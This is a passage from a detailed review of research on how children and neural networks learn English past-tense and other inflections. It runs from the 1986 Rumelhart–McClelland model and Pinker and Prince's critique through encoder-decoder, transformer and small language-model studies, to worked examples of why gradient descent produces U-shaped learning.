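Steven Pinker and Alan Prince published a long critique of the network in the journal *Cognition* in 1988. They argued that its failures came from doing without rules, so more units or better training would not help. Marchman's *Rules and Regularities in the Acquisition of the English Past Tense* (1988) describes Pinker and Prince's own account in three steps. Children first memorize each past form whole. They then notice what the regular forms share and extract a rule, which they apply too widely. Finally, a further mechanism determines which verbs the rule covers.

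Marchman pointed out that this leaves the recovery unexplained. Children hear adults say "went" before they start saying "goed", so something else must prompt them to start using that evidence. Pinker and Prince wrote that "little needs to be said" about this change. Marchman also tested 38 children aged three to nine. The five-year-olds made the most errors, but they got only about 37% of past forms wrong. If they had a rule at that age, they were not applying it to every verb. The blocking account that Marcus, Pinker and others developed later avoids both problems by attributing the errors to failures of memory.

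### Sounds, homophones and blends

Some of Pinker and Prince's objections concern the code for sounds. For example, the invented words "papatap" and "patapap" both break into the triples #pa, pap, apa, pat, ata, tap and ap#, so the network cannot tell them apart. This matters little in practice for English, as Rumelhart and McClelland knew of no two real words with the same triples. Joel Lachter and Thomas Bever made a more general complaint, which Plunkett reports in *Connectionists Approaches to Language Processing and Acquisition*. They argued that the code already picks out the sound patterns that matter for the English past tense, so part of the network's success is due to the people who designed it. Later networks replaced the triples with a row of slots for consonants and vowels. Ling made the same complaint about the slots, which also exclude many longer verbs.

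Homophones are a harder problem. The past tense of "ring" is "rang" for a bell but "ringed" for a city surrounded by troops, and the past tense of "wring" is "wrung". A network that receives only sounds has to treat all three verbs alike. In their 2014 review of the dispute, *Quasiregularity and Its Discontents*, Seidenberg and Plaut answer that Rumelhart and McClelland had simply left meaning out. Joanisse and Seidenberg's 1999 network used both sound and meaning, and it gave the three verbs different past tenses. Pinker and Michael Ullman objected that this network had one unit for each word's meaning, which amounted to the list of stored words in their own theory. A 2009 version that spread each meaning over many units got the same results. The homophone objection therefore holds against the 1986 network but not against networks in general.

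The dispute also covers verbs that sound alike but have different past tenses. In baseball, a batter whose high hit is caught has "flied out", although birds "flew". Pinker and his colleagues explained this by grammar, arguing that the baseball verb comes from the noun "fly" and that verbs made from nouns take the regular past tense. When they asked people to rate sentences from 1 to 7, "flied out to left field" averaged 4.25, the supposedly ungrammatical "flew out to left field" averaged 3.94, and "He flied off the handle" averaged 1.81. Seidenberg and Plaut think that closeness in meaning to the ordinary verb explains such ratings better. The small gap in the baseball example is evidence against a strict grammatical ban, though the ratings across the whole experiment favoured the grammatical account on average.

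The blends, such as "membled", point to a more basic weakness. Each output unit turns on or stays off independently of the others, so nothing ensures that the active units form one pronounceable word. The network also has no general way to copy a stem. It has to learn from examples that a k in the stem goes with a k in the past tense, and likewise for every other sound. A rule that adds -ed leaves the stem unchanged, whatever it sounds like, which is why an English speaker can immediately turn the invented verb "ploamph" into "ploamphed". Rumelhart and McClelland suggested that connections among the output units might remove the strangest blends, but they had not tried it.

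Ling measured how much the lack of copying matters. He compared multilayer networks with a symbolic program that builds a decision tree for each position in the past tense. A tree chooses a sound by asking a series of questions about the sounds in the stem, and its branches translate into rules such as "if the fourth sound is k and the word ends there, add t". Both learners trained on regular verbs only, and then produced past tenses for regular verbs they had not seen:

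| Verbs in training | Network | Network with copy connections | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.3% | 14.6% | 55.4% |
| 300 | 58.2% | 59.8% | 87.0% |
| 500 | 67.9% | 82.6% | 92.5% |
| 1,000 | 87.3% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

Copy connections link each input unit directly to the matching output unit. In most of their errors, the networks dropped or altered sounds in the stem, so the 1986 sound code was not the only cause of the blends.

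Ling's results indicate that a learner needs fewer examples if it is inclined to copy stems and encodes sounds in a way that makes copying easy. This is narrower than his conclusion that symbolic programs are better models of this kind of learning. He gave the trees the option of copying a sound they had no examples for, and without it their score after 50 verbs falls from 55.4% to 30.0%. The encoding also matters. After training on 500 regular and irregular verbs, the trees got 76.3% of new verbs right and the network 56.6%, but the trees got only 54.4% when Ling gave them the same phonetic features as the network. These results are a good reason to think children have some inclination to copy stems, but the tests concern new verbs and don't explain why children's errors come and go.

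### Where the dip comes from

Pinker and Prince's most damaging objection was to the training schedule. The network began to add -ed to irregular verbs exactly when Rumelhart and McClelland gave it several hundred regular ones, whereas children hear both kinds from the start. Rumelhart and McClelland acknowledged that the schedule exaggerated how abruptly a child's vocabulary grows. But they argued that a child can learn the past tense only of verbs whose present tense she already knows, so the relevant verbs are those in her own vocabulary rather than all the verbs she hears, and her vocabulary does grow suddenly at some point.

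The child data counted against both versions of the idea. Seidenberg and Plaut report that Marcus and colleagues compared children's overregularization with their caregivers' speech and found that the errors were unrelated to the properties of that input. A sudden influx of regular verbs in what children hear is therefore a poor explanation. Marcus's figures on the children's own vocabulary also went against the idea, although the timing of Brian's verb errors fitted it.

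This left open whether a network needs such a jump. Plunkett and Marchman tried networks with a hidden layer, a set of units between input and output that allows more complicated relationships to be learned. Plunkett describes simulations of this kind with a constant vocabulary of 500 invented words, each three sounds long. Some words took a suffix, some changed their vowel, some stayed the same, and a few had an unrelated past form, like "go" and "went". The researchers varied the number of words in each group and how often each word appeared, but kept both fixed within a simulation. The networks still extended one group's pattern to words from another, and which errors they made depended on these frequencies. In their 1991 paper, Plunkett and Marchman reported dips on individual verbs without changing the vocabulary. In 1993 they obtained U-shaped learning with a vocabulary that grew gradually.

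Westermann's *Emergent Modularity and U-Shaped Learning in a Constructivist Neural Network* (1998) also kept the verbs constant but let the network grow. Every training pass included all 1,066 English verbs, in proportion to their frequency. The stem was connected to the output both directly and through a hidden layer that started with two units. Each hidden unit responded to stems in a region of similar sounds. When learning stalled, the program added a unit in the region with the most errors, so that similar verbs with different past tenses, such as "hear" and "fear", could eventually have separate units.

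Many irregular verbs, including "saw", "told" and "rang", were correct at first, then regularized, then correct again, and they went wrong at different times. Westermann traced the errors to a shift from the network's direct connections to its hidden layer. The direct connections handled about 60% of the irregular forms correctly at the start. As the hidden layer grew, it took over these verbs, but it still had few units, and those units also responded to similar regular verbs. The errors stopped once the irregular verbs had units that responded mostly to them. Deleting the hidden layer's output after training left 97% of regular verbs correct but only 16% of irregular ones. A single learning procedure had thus produced something like Pinker's proposed division between a rule and a memory.

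Much like children, the network regularized rare irregular verbs more often than frequent ones. It regularized the ten most frequent in only 0.16% of cases and the ten least frequent in 37.7%. But its overall error rate peaked very early at 25% and then fell to 2.4%, whereas Adam and Sarah produced hundreds of correct irregular forms before their first error. The network also had an easier task than the 1986 one. It only had to pick one of 23 kinds of past tense and never had to produce the word, so it could not make errors like "membled".

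The models that do show a dip get it in very different ways:

| Model | What changes during training, besides what is learned |
|---|---|
| Rumelhart and McClelland, 1986 | The researchers go from 10 verbs to 420 at once |
| Plunkett and Marchman, 1991 | Nothing |
| Plunkett and Marchman, 1993 | The researchers add verbs gradually |
| Ling's symbolic program, 1993 | The researchers change how often a verb must occur before the program stores it as an exception |
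| Westermann, 1998 | The network adds units where it makes most errors |

A learning curve that matches children's is weak evidence when the researcher's training schedule produces it. Rumelhart and McClelland could presumably have moved the dip to pass 50 by adding the regular verbs then. Their simulation shows that a network without explicit rules can lose irregular forms and recover them, which many people had doubted, but it gives little reason to think that children's errors have the same cause. The symbolic program has the same problem, since someone had to adjust its memory setting by hand to get the curve. Dips that appear while training stays constant are more informative because the researcher has not chosen when they happen. However, they do not always occur. Westermann reports that Brian MacWhinney and Jared Leinbach's 1991 network learned regular verbs perfectly and never unlearned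 an irregular form.

### What the dispute settled

Seidenberg and Plaut wrote their review some 25 years after the original chapter. They have built such networks themselves, so they are not neutral. They say it is unclear who won the dispute, but they think the network's central ideas have clearly spread through the study of language, where researchers now pay much more attention to statistical patterns in what people hear.

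Seidenberg and Plaut also argue that the evidence shows regular and irregular verbs differ by degree. If a rule produces every regular form without regard to sound or meaning, neither should affect whether people use -ed. Yet the adults in Berko's study often gave "bing" an irregular past. Michael Ramscar (2002) put the invented verb "frink" into stories. After a story about drinking, people preferred "frank", by analogy with "drank", and after one about eye trouble they preferred "frinked", by analogy with "blinked". Defenders of the rule can reply that a similar word in memory sometimes interferes with it. Seidenberg and Plaut concede that this might be right, but object that a theory becomes very hard to test if it adds an outside influence for each result that doesn't fit.

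No single network covered all the main findings. Seidenberg and Plaut compare the succession of networks to a game of Whack-A-Mole, in which solving one problem exposed another. Pinker's competing account had not been fully implemented on a computer, so nobody could check whether its rule and memory would together produce the errors it was meant to explain. It also lacked an explanation of how a child acquires the rule. Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell reopened the question in 2018 with a much more powerful kind of network.

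## Irregular verbs in later networks and in language models

The 1986 network's independent output units produced blends like "membled". Machine translation researchers later developed networks that build their output in order, one piece at a time. Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, trained such a network on English verbs, and it learned the past tense almost perfectly. A network can evidently learn the past tense without built-in rules, but the findings on whether it learns the way children do are much less favourable.

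### How an encoder-decoder spells out a verb

The network is an encoder-decoder. The encoder reads the stem one sound at a time. Each sound has its own list of 300 numbers, which training adjusts, and the encoder turns these lists into a description of every sound in its context. The decoder then produces the past tense, also one sound at a time. At each step it uses the stem and the sounds it has already produced to assign a probability to every possible sound and to a marker that ends the word. A mechanism called attention gives some parts of the stem more weight than others at each step, so the k in "walk" can count most when the decoder is about to produce a k.

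The probability of a whole past-tense form is the product of the probabilities at each step. Suppose that for "walk" the decoder assigns probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.99 to the three sounds of the stem, 0.95 to the final t, and 0.99 to the end marker. Then "walked" has a probability of about 0.90, and all other possible outputs share the remaining 0.10. This design handles words of any length and keeps their sounds in order, so "papatap" and "patapap" no longer have the same representation.

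Kirov and Cotterell used 4,039 English verbs, 168 of them irregular, training the network on 80% and keeping the rest for testing. Each verb appeared once per pass through the list, however common it is in English. For comparison, they ran a program by Adam Albright and Bruce Hayes that works out explicit rules from the same pairs of forms. The table gives the percentage of verbs each learner got right.

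| Verbs | Encoder-decoder | Rule program |
|---|---|---|
| Regular, in training | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Regular, new | 98.9 | 100.0 |
| Irregular, in training | 97.6 | 0.0 |
| Irregular, new | 28.6 | 0.0 |

An adult would also regularize an unfamiliar verb, so the network's low score on new irregular verbs is not a failure. It got five right in the test set. Three were "retold", "partook" and "withdrew", which contain verbs it had already learned, and a fourth, "slung", resembles "clung" and "flung". It regularized the other new irregular verbs, producing forms such as "throwed". Its few errors on new regular verbs included "thun" as the past tense of "thin" and "drooled" as the past tense of "drawl", but it produced no blends like "ated".

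A second version learned four forms of each verb at once, with a tag on the stem indicating which one to produce. It learned the past tense in fewer passes, presumably because endings share sound patterns. For example, -ed and -s both change pronunciation after sounds like k. This answers Pinker and Prince's objection that a past-tense network could not use the patterns the past tense shares with other endings. The network still cannot distinguish homophones like "write" and "right".

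### Invented verbs and random seeds

Albright and Hayes had earlier asked adults for the past tense of invented verbs such as "rife". Most people add -ed, but some give irregular forms such as "rofe", and the proportions vary from verb to verb. Kirov and Cotterell checked whether the forms to which their network assigned higher probabilities were also the ones that more people produced. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.48 for regular forms and 0.45 for irregular ones. The rule program's correlations were 0.35 and 0.36, respectively.

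Those figures came from one trained network. Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019), in *Are we there yet?*, trained ten networks on each of two verb lists. Networks trained on the same list differed only in their random seed. All 20 learned the real verbs almost perfectly, but their correlations with people ranged from 0.15 to 0.56 for regular forms and from 0.23 to 0.41 for irregular ones. Kirov and Cotterell's results were near the top of these ranges.

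The reason seems to be that the networks are far more certain than people. For the invented verb "nold", one network gave "nolded" a probability of 98.7%, "nelt" 1.2% and "neelded" 0.04%. Most of its other answers were just as lopsided. The networks nearly always agreed on the first choice, usually the regular form, but rarely on the second. So the differences between invented verbs lie in the last one or two percent of probability, where a network's random starting point has a large effect. Training doesn't correct this, because it rewards only one past tense per verb. But people also hear mostly correct forms, and their answers still vary.

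Perhaps each run should represent one speaker instead of the average speaker. Corkery and colleagues tried this with 50 networks, drawing 100 past tenses per verb from each. The pooled networks, like the adults, produced more irregular forms for invented verbs that resemble many real irregular ones. But they still matched people less well on individual verbs than Albright and Hayes's program did. This is strange, because that program failed on every irregular verb in the earlier table. A learner can predict adults' preferences among new forms quite well without being able to produce "went", and the reverse also holds.

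Changing what the network has to produce may help. Calderone, Hathout and Bonami (*Not quite there yet*, 2021) entered a 2021 competition to predict judgments of invented English, German and Dutch verbs. Their network produced only the pattern of the inflected form, such as "anything plus -ed", without spelling out the stem, and it came second. A network that received such patterns as extra input but still had to spell out whole words did poorly.

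### Dips and oscillations

Kirov and Cotterell kept the training verbs constant, so changes to the verbs could not have caused any dip in accuracy. They did not find a clear U-shaped curve for irregular verbs as a group, but individual verbs went back and forth between correct and incorrect forms. The network's past tense of "fly" was "flied" after 6 passes, "flew" after 31, "flied" after 40, a form like "flay" after 42, and "flied" again after 47. After two more reversals, it settled on "flew" at pass 70. Kirov and Cotterell called this a micro U-shape, a term they took from Plunkett and Marchman's work on individual verbs.

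Kodner, Khalifa and colleagues (2023), in *Re-Evaluating the Evaluation of Neural Morphological Inflection Models*, reply that this is oscillation and that nobody has reported it in children. The second claim is slightly too strong, because Abe's error rates also rose and fell, and he used "comed" and "came" side by side. The network's reversals could reflect a similar mixture. If it gave "flew" and "flied" nearly equal probabilities, a tiny change in its weights would be enough to make the other form more probable.

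The first part of the criticism seems right. U-shaped learning has to begin with correct forms, and all four verbs in Kirov and Cotterell's table begin with a wrong one: "clinged", "misleaded", "flied" and an unchanged "catch". This may be because they trained the network on every verb equally often, so that "go" appeared no more than "compartmentalize". Children hear "went" thousands of times before they have met most regular verbs, which gives common irregular verbs a head start that they did not have in this training. Kirov and Cotterell chose equal exposure because people seem to extend a pattern according to how many different words follow it.

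### Learning from a child-sized vocabulary

Kodner and colleagues measured development by vocabulary size, because a network's pass through 3,000 verbs is not much like a month of childhood. They trained networks on 100 words, then on 200 including the first 100, and so on up to 1,000 words for English and Arabic and 600 for German. Children learn most of their inflections from a vocabulary of this size. The English and German words came from speech to children. Transcripts of Arabic speech to children lacked suitable annotation, so the Arabic frequencies came from a collection of other text.

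Kodner and colleagues drew words both with equal chances, as most earlier studies had, and in proportion to their frequency. Frequency weighting made common words likely to enter the training set early and left mostly rarer ones for the test, which are the words a child is more likely to have to work out. With 100 English training words, average accuracy across their models was 66.3% under equal chances and 59.5% under frequency weighting, so the usual method overstates learners' accuracy. They drew five samples each way, and accuracy on the best and worst samples typically differed by five or six percentage points.

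In English, two of the three networks mostly overregularized once they had the full 1,000 words. The third, a transformer (the design behind today's language models), made more errors of other kinds. These included over-irregularization, which is using an irregular pattern on a regular verb, such as "twet" for "tweet", and forms with no obvious source, such as "correspood" for "correspond". The most accurate of the three networks had a brief rise in errors at 300 words, but it came from over-irregularization, an error children almost never make. *The Greedy and Recursive Search for Morphological Productivity* (Belth, Payne and colleagues, 2021) cites a rate of 0.2% from the most comprehensive study.

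Arabic has two plural suffixes, one mainly masculine and one mainly feminine, and about 30 "broken" plural patterns that change the inside of the word. Children learning Palestinian Arabic go through two dips, according to a 1999 study by Dorit Ravid and Rola Farah. They start putting the feminine suffix on nouns that take the masculine one, and on nouns that take a broken plural. The best network showed neither dip. In most of its errors, it chose the wrong broken pattern or applied a broken pattern to a noun that takes a suffix, and children very rarely make either error. It seldom confused the two suffixes, which is the main error children make.

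The network matched children more closely on German plurals. It overused -e, which children acquire very early, and for a time it overextended the rare -s, as children also do. It still made more errors than children, but they appeared in roughly the same order.

The missing dips are weaker evidence than they look, because none of the test words appeared in training. A network can't stop producing "flew" if it was never trained on "fly". The study therefore shows how the networks handle unfamiliar words, but not whether they make errors on familiar ones. The comparison of error types avoids this problem, because Berko's children also faced unfamiliar words and hardly ever said "glang". However, it rests on only one of the five samples, and in Arabic the network learned the standard language while the children spoke a dialect.

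In *Evaluating learning trajectories of neural morphology acquisition models* (2025), the journal version, Kodner, Khalifa and colleagues still blame much of the disagreement on inconsistent training and testing. *Some innate characteristics of neural network models of morphological inflection* (2025), a companion article that Kodner co-wrote, lists three weaknesses that have persisted since the 1980s: networks generalize poorly when they have seen few of a word's possible forms, they over-irregularize, and they do not develop as children do. Their persistence might mean that these weaknesses are inherent to this whole class of networks, but nearly all these networks learned from lists of paired words, so the task could also be the cause.

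### When no pattern has a majority

In English, -ed is both the productive past-tense ending and the most common one, so a learner that has found the productive pattern looks the same as one that favours the most common pattern. German plurals make it possible to tell the two apart. Gary Marcus and colleagues argued in 1995 that the German default is the rare ending -s, which speakers use for surnames, acronyms and words that sound foreign. They predicted that networks would extend the most frequent ending instead.

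McCurdy, Goldwater and Lopez (2020), in *Inflecting when there's no majority*, tested both halves of this argument. They asked 150 German speakers for the plurals of 24 invented nouns. Half rhymed with real words, like "Bral" with "Fall", and half sounded odd, like "Plaupf".

| Ending | Example | Share of German nouns | Given to rhyming nouns | Given to odd nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -(e)n | Strasse, Strassen | 48% | 25.0% | 34.7% |
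| -e | Hund, Hunde | 27% | 45.3% | 44.7% |
| None | Daumen, Daumen | 17% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| -er | Kind, Kinder | 4% | 17.4% | 6.7% |
| -s | Auto, Autos | 4% | 4.2% | 6.4% |

Speakers used -s more often for the odd nouns, but still only 6% of the time, and they also used -(e)n more often. This is weak evidence that -s is the only default. McCurdy and colleagues suspect that the 1995 study found a stronger preference for -s because it presented some of the nouns as family names, which always take -s.

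The prediction about networks was better supported. An encoder-decoder like Kirov and Cotterell's extended -e, the ending speakers produced most, but its answers lacked the variety of the speakers' and did not shift towards -(e)n and -s for odd nouns. The test was deliberately hard, since the speakers saw every noun with the neuter article and neuter nouns have no strong majority ending.

Errors can also be concentrated in a small class of verbs. Zhang (2026), in *Not All Irregularity Is Equal*, trained two transformers on the past tense of 3,958 Japanese verbs, with five seeds each. Both averaged about 97% accuracy. Most verbs ending in -eru drop -ru and add -ta, as "taberu" (eat) becomes "tabeta". A few double the t instead, so "keru" (kick) becomes "ketta". Only 37 of the verbs in Zhang's data (0.9%) do this, but they caused 30% of one network's errors and 43% of the other's. These errors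 typically left out the doubling, as in "akirekaeta" for "akirekaetta". They resemble "goed" because they follow the pattern of most similar verbs.

Zhang then removed these 37 verbs, which raised one network's accuracy from 97.7% to 99.75%. Removing all 157 verbs that the study classes as irregular raised it only to 98.95%. Zhang concludes that this small group disrupts learning more than irregularity in general does. But the test had only about 390 verbs, so the network made nine errors before any removal, one without the 37 verbs and four without the 157. Zhang ran each condition once and also took the removed verbs out of the test, which would have reduced the errors even if the network had learned the remaining verbs no better. The other network made four errors after each removal. The results clearly show that errors are concentrated in the small group, but not that the group affects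 how other verbs are learned. The study has no data from children, so it cannot show whether they say "keta" for "ketta".

### A learner that searches for rules

Belth and colleagues built a learner of the opposite kind, which looks for explicit rules and drops any rule with too many exceptions. The limit comes from the Tolerance Principle, which the linguist Charles Yang proposed. If a rule could apply to N words, a child will use it productively only if the number of exceptions, e, satisfies

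e ≤ N / ln N

where ln is the natural logarithm. The idea is that children adopt a rule when it saves processing effort, and a long list of exceptions cancels the saving.

For 50 words the limit is 50 / 3.91 = 12.8, so a rule can have at most 12 exceptions. For 500 words it is 500 / 6.21 = 80.5, or 80 exceptions. The limit rises with vocabulary but falls as a share of it, from 24% to 16%. A child whose first 50 verbs include 20 irregular ones therefore has no -ed rule and must memorize every past tense, including "walked". If she later knows 500 verbs and 75 are irregular, the rule becomes productive. She can then say "goed", even though the mix of verbs she hears is the same.

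The learner starts with all the words and checks whether the most frequent ending passes the test. If not, it splits the words by some property, such as gender or final sound, and checks again within each group. It continues until every word either follows a rule or is listed as an exception. For English verbs, it found the three pronunciations of -ed and the sounds that each one follows.

Belth and colleagues simulated 100 English-learning children by drawing vocabularies of 50 to 1,000 words from speech to children. The plural -s and the -ing form became productive at 50 words, and -ed consistently did so by about 500, which agrees with Brown's order. The past tense came later because it has many exceptions, while plurals have very few and -ing has none. However, the comparison covers only three endings, two of which tied for first, so chance could produce the right order fairly easily.

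Belth and colleagues also tested the learner on irregular verbs from its training set, which is the appropriate test for a U-shaped curve. Its accuracy on them fell twice, each time as its accuracy on new verbs rose sharply, apparently because it had just acquired a rule. All its errors on new verbs were overregularizations, except when it had no rule yet and had to guess. It therefore reproduced the asymmetry that Kodner and colleagues later found missing in networks. It is less clear what restores the irregular forms. The learner is supposed to store exceptions to its rules, and the paper does not explain why stored forms should go wrong for a while. An all-or-nothing rule also does not explain why children mix correct and incorrect forms for so long.

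On the invented German nouns, the learner's results correlated significantly with the speakers' for four of the five endings after training on 400 words, while the encoder-decoder's did so for none after 8,700. However, the learner had no information about the nouns' gender in this version of the test, whereas the speakers had seen a neuter article. When Belth and colleagues labeled the nouns as neuter for the learner, its correlations for -(e)n and -e turned negative, and it gave -s to 44% of the odd nouns, compared with 6% for the speakers.

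Much of this success comes from what the designers supplied. The learner can only add endings, so it cannot produce "twet" by changing a vowel unless it copies a stored word. It also receives each stem already paired with its inflected form and labelled as past, plural or progressive. The German version is given the gender of its training nouns as well, and Belth and colleagues removed vowel changes from the German plurals. If children bring similar restrictions to the task, the learner may be a good model of them, but its lack of over-irregularization is then an assumption of the design rather than a finding.

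### Language models that only read text

Children have to learn from ordinary speech that "go" and "went" are forms of the same verb, without being given them as a pair. Language models face the same problem. In *Modeling Overregularization in Children with Small Language Models*, Haga, Sugawara and colleagues (2024) tested whether small language models overregularize while learning.

Haga and colleagues used three bodies of text: about five million words from conversations with American children, 500,000 sentences from Wikipedia, and a mixture of the two. Two of their three models were small versions of GPT, with 11 million and 30 million weights, which predict text from left to right. The third, BabyBERTa, fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. They trained every combination of model and text with five random seeds. In the main experiments they split the text into single characters,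 so that the models could in principle detect the letters "-ed".

Haga and colleagues extended the minimal-pair test to sets of three sentences. They wrote 1,000 sets, such as "John wrote this article", "John writed this article" and "John wroted this article". At each checkpoint they used only verbs whose base and past forms had already appeared in the model's training data. Unlike Kodner's test, theirs therefore used familiar verbs.

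Averaged over all verbs, the GPT models' accuracy dipped roughly between training steps 200 and 4,000. But most of the models began at or below 50% correct, so their accuracy had little room to fall, and they were still near 50% when training ended at about step 12,000. After its early training, BabyBERTa preferred the wrong forms more than 80% of the time.

These figures are not error rates as the child studies use the term, since a model can fail by a tiny margin on forms that it would hardly ever produce. A model can also fail without any -ed rule. Many of the sentences contain no word like "yesterday", so a present-tense verb would fit just as well. Suppose a model gives the letters of "write" a probability of 0.002 and those of "wrote" 0.0001. If it then adds a d one time in ten, "writed" gets 0.0002, twice the probability of "wrote". Haga and colleagues similarly suggest that forms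 that stay close to a common base form may benefit from its frequency.

### Which verbs dipped

One group of verbs came closer to the pattern in children. It consists of "bring", "buy", "catch", "teach", "have" and "make", which change or lose sounds and end in t or d. The smaller GPT model, trained on speech to children, went through these phases:

- Up to about step 1,000 it preferred the overregularized forms.
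- From 1,000 to 2,000 it preferred the correct ones.
- From 2,000 to 4,000 it went back to forms like "maked".
- After 4,000 it gradually returned to the correct forms, though its preferences kept fluctuating.

The last three phases match the sequence seen in children, and Haga and colleagues did not change the training text to produce them. The first phase has no counterpart in children. Within the group, "have" and "make" had the clearest curves and the best final scores. A few verbs outside the group, including "come", "break", "lose" and "read", also dipped and recovered.

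These verbs all have a past tense spelled much like the base form. A child has to learn to change the vowel in "read", for example, but its written past tense is identical to its present, so the model only has to learn not to add -ed. A dip in the model's performance on "read" therefore reflects a different task from the one a child faces. With eight verb classes, several models and curves that fluctuate throughout training, it would not be surprising if one class looked child-like by chance. The result is promising, but confirming it would require a larger and more stable model.

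For "shut", "hurt" and "upset", which don't change in the past tense, the model preferred the correct form throughout training. This agrees with Kuczaj's finding that children make relatively few errors on such verbs, but a model could get these right because "shut" is common in its training data and "shutted" never appears. In five of the eight classes, the model still preferred the overregularized form at the end of training, whereas children eventually stop making such errors. The worst class was that of "build", "bend" and "spend", where it chose forms like "builded" about 90% of the time.

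Haga and colleagues found no strong relation between a verb's frequency and a model's accuracy on it. For the GPT model trained on speech to children, the correlation was 0.42, which is not obviously weaker than the link Marcus found between children's accuracy on a verb and how often their parents used it. For BabyBERTa, the correlation was −0.29, so the model did somewhat worse on common verbs, the reverse of the pattern in children.

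When the GPT models preferred a wrong form, it was usually the base plus -ed, as in "eated", and less often the past plus -ed, as in "ated". Young children have the same preference. In Kuczaj's data it reversed as they got older, but it never reversed in the GPT models. BabyBERTa mostly preferred forms like "ated". Only the version trained on Wikipedia moved from "eated" to "ated" as children do, and it did not show the U-shaped curve, so no model reproduced both findings. The test included only two kinds of wrong form, so it could not show whether the models would accept "brang" for "brought" or "pang" for "pinged".

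### How tokenization can hide "-ed"

Most language models process text as tokens rather than characters. A program called a tokenizer first divides the text into these units, which the model learns to predict. The usual method starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces until it has a vocabulary of a chosen size (8,192 in this study). Common words end up as single tokens.

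The network receives each token only as its number in a list. "Want" might be number 512 and "wanted" number 1,907, and these numbers carry no information about the four letters the words share, or about the ending that "wanted" shares with "walked". The model can learn to use all of these words without learning that -ed forms a past tense. The ending appears separately only in words too rare to have their own token, such as "blinked" if the tokenizer divides it into "blink" and "ed". Such a model might never prefer "goed" to "went" simply because it has no -ed rule to overapply, so the absence of this error would not show that it had learned the rule's limits.

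Haga and colleagues checked their tokenizer and found that it kept many past-tense verbs whole. They then made a version that divided inflected forms into pieces. With this version, the models' preference for correct forms rose to about 60% at the end of training, although a visible -ed might be expected to produce more errors like "writed". This is still far below a child's eventual accuracy. But it shows that a result about overregularization can depend on how the text was divided before training, so a comparison between two models means little unless both divide verbs in the same way.

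Testing models on invented verbs would help distinguish these possibilities. A model that assigns a higher probability to "yesterday he ricked" than to "yesterday he rick" must have a general pattern for the past tense. Haga and colleagues list such a test among their next steps. Repeating the test at successive checkpoints would show whether the errors on familiar verbs begin when the general pattern appears, as they did for Adam.

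## Why training produces temporary errors and ordered stages

Gradient descent changes a network's weights to reduce its total error over many examples. Verbs share weights, so a change that helps a hundred verbs can harm one. A network can therefore lose a form it had right, even when its training data stays the same. Westermann's network lost "saw" and "told" for a while this way, and a small GPT model went back to preferring "maked". Related mathematics explains why networks learn some patterns before others, and why they sometimes learn them suddenly.

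### A shared weight, worked by hand

A made-up network, small enough to calculate by hand, illustrates the effect. It has one weight shared by all verbs and a separate weight for each verb. Its output for a verb is the shared weight plus that verb's own weight. The target output is +1 for a regular verb and −1 for an irregular verb, and a verb's error is its target minus its output. Each pass through the verbs adds 0.04 times each verb's error to that verb's own weight, and 0.04 times the sum of all the errors to the shared weight.

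Suppose the network has already learned one irregular verb and one regular verb. Their updates to the shared weight cancelled out, so it is still 0, and their own weights are −1 and +1. Training then adds 20 new regular verbs, whose own weights start at 0. Each has an error of 1, so in a single pass the shared weight rises by 0.04 × 20 = 0.8. The irregular verb's output moves from −1 to −0.2, although its own weight has not changed.

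| After pass | Shared weight | Irregular verb's own weight | Irregular verb's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1 | 0.80 | −1.00 | −0.20 |
| 2 | 0.86 | −1.03 | −0.17 |
| 3 | 0.87 | −1.07 | −0.20 |
| 15 | 0.87 | −1.38 | −0.51 |
| 55 | 0.87 | −1.77 | −0.90 |

The damage takes one pass and the repair takes more than fifty, because 20 verbs push the shared weight up while only one verb adjusts the irregular weight. The irregular weight eventually settles at −1.87, more negative than before, because it now has to cancel a regular tendency that did not exist when the network first learned the verb. If a positive output means adding -ed, this network never produces "goed", but at −0.17 a little randomness would be enough to make it do so.

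This dip occurs only if the input changes during training, as it did when Rumelhart and McClelland went from 10 verbs to 420. If the network had trained on all 22 verbs from the start, with every weight at 0, the irregular verb's output would have risen to +0.76 in the first pass and then fallen slowly towards −1. The network would have got the verb wrong at first and right only later. Sharing explains how regular verbs can cause errors on an irregular one, but not, by itself, why the network gets the irregular verb right beforehand.

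### A dip when the data never change

*The Dynamics of Quasiregular Neural Learning* (Sabatelli, 2026) replaces verbs with a curve to study dips that occur without a change of input. The network receives a number x between 0 and 1 and has to output the height of the curve at that point. The curve is a sine wave, sin(2πx), except between x = 0.55 and 0.70, where it is 0.8 higher. The sine wave represents the regular pattern, and the raised stretch represents the irregular verbs.

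The network has two hidden layers of 128 units each. Sabatelli trained it on 256 points for 1,200 passes and repeated this with 20 seeds. About 15% of the points lay in the raised stretch, and every pass included all of them.

To follow the exceptions, Sabatelli measured how far the network's output in the middle of the raised stretch lay above the sine wave. This exception offset is 0 if the network treats the stretch as regular and 0.8 if its output is correct. The offset was about 0.65 early in training, then fell to 0.43 before rising towards 0.8. The network's error on the regular points fell throughout, so while the offset was falling, the network was improving on the regular pattern and its outputs for the exceptions were moving towards that pattern.

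The dip was deeper when exceptions were rare. When 40% of the training points were in the raised stretch, the offset hardly fell after its early peak. When 2.5% were, or about six points, it fell by about 0.5. Similarly, children and Westermann's network make more errors on uncommon irregular verbs than on common ones.

Sabatelli then added the same raised stretch to three other curves. Two of them also produced a dip, and on one of these the offset fell from 0.768 to 0.412. The third, which combines a cubic curve with a faster wave, produced almost no dip (0.005). Sabatelli does not settle what causes the difference.

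The formulas suggest that the dip comes from where the network's output starts, which is usually close to zero before training. Where Sabatelli measured the offset, the sine wave averages −0.70, so a network that output zero would have an offset of 0.70 without having learned anything about the exception. Its output would then fall to fit the sine wave and rise again to fit the raised stretch. The same applies to the other two curves with a dip, which average −0.89 and −0.69 there. The curve without a dip averages +0.48, so a network starting at zero has an offset of −0.48 and can rise past the regular value to the exceptional one without turning back.

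If this is right, much of the early success comes from where the outputs happen to start. The network's error on the exceptions fell by a factor of 1.5 to 2 before the dip, which might be real learning, but learning the average height of the whole curve, 0.12, would also reduce that error. An easy test would be to move the raised stretch to the part of the sine wave above zero, which should make the dip disappear.

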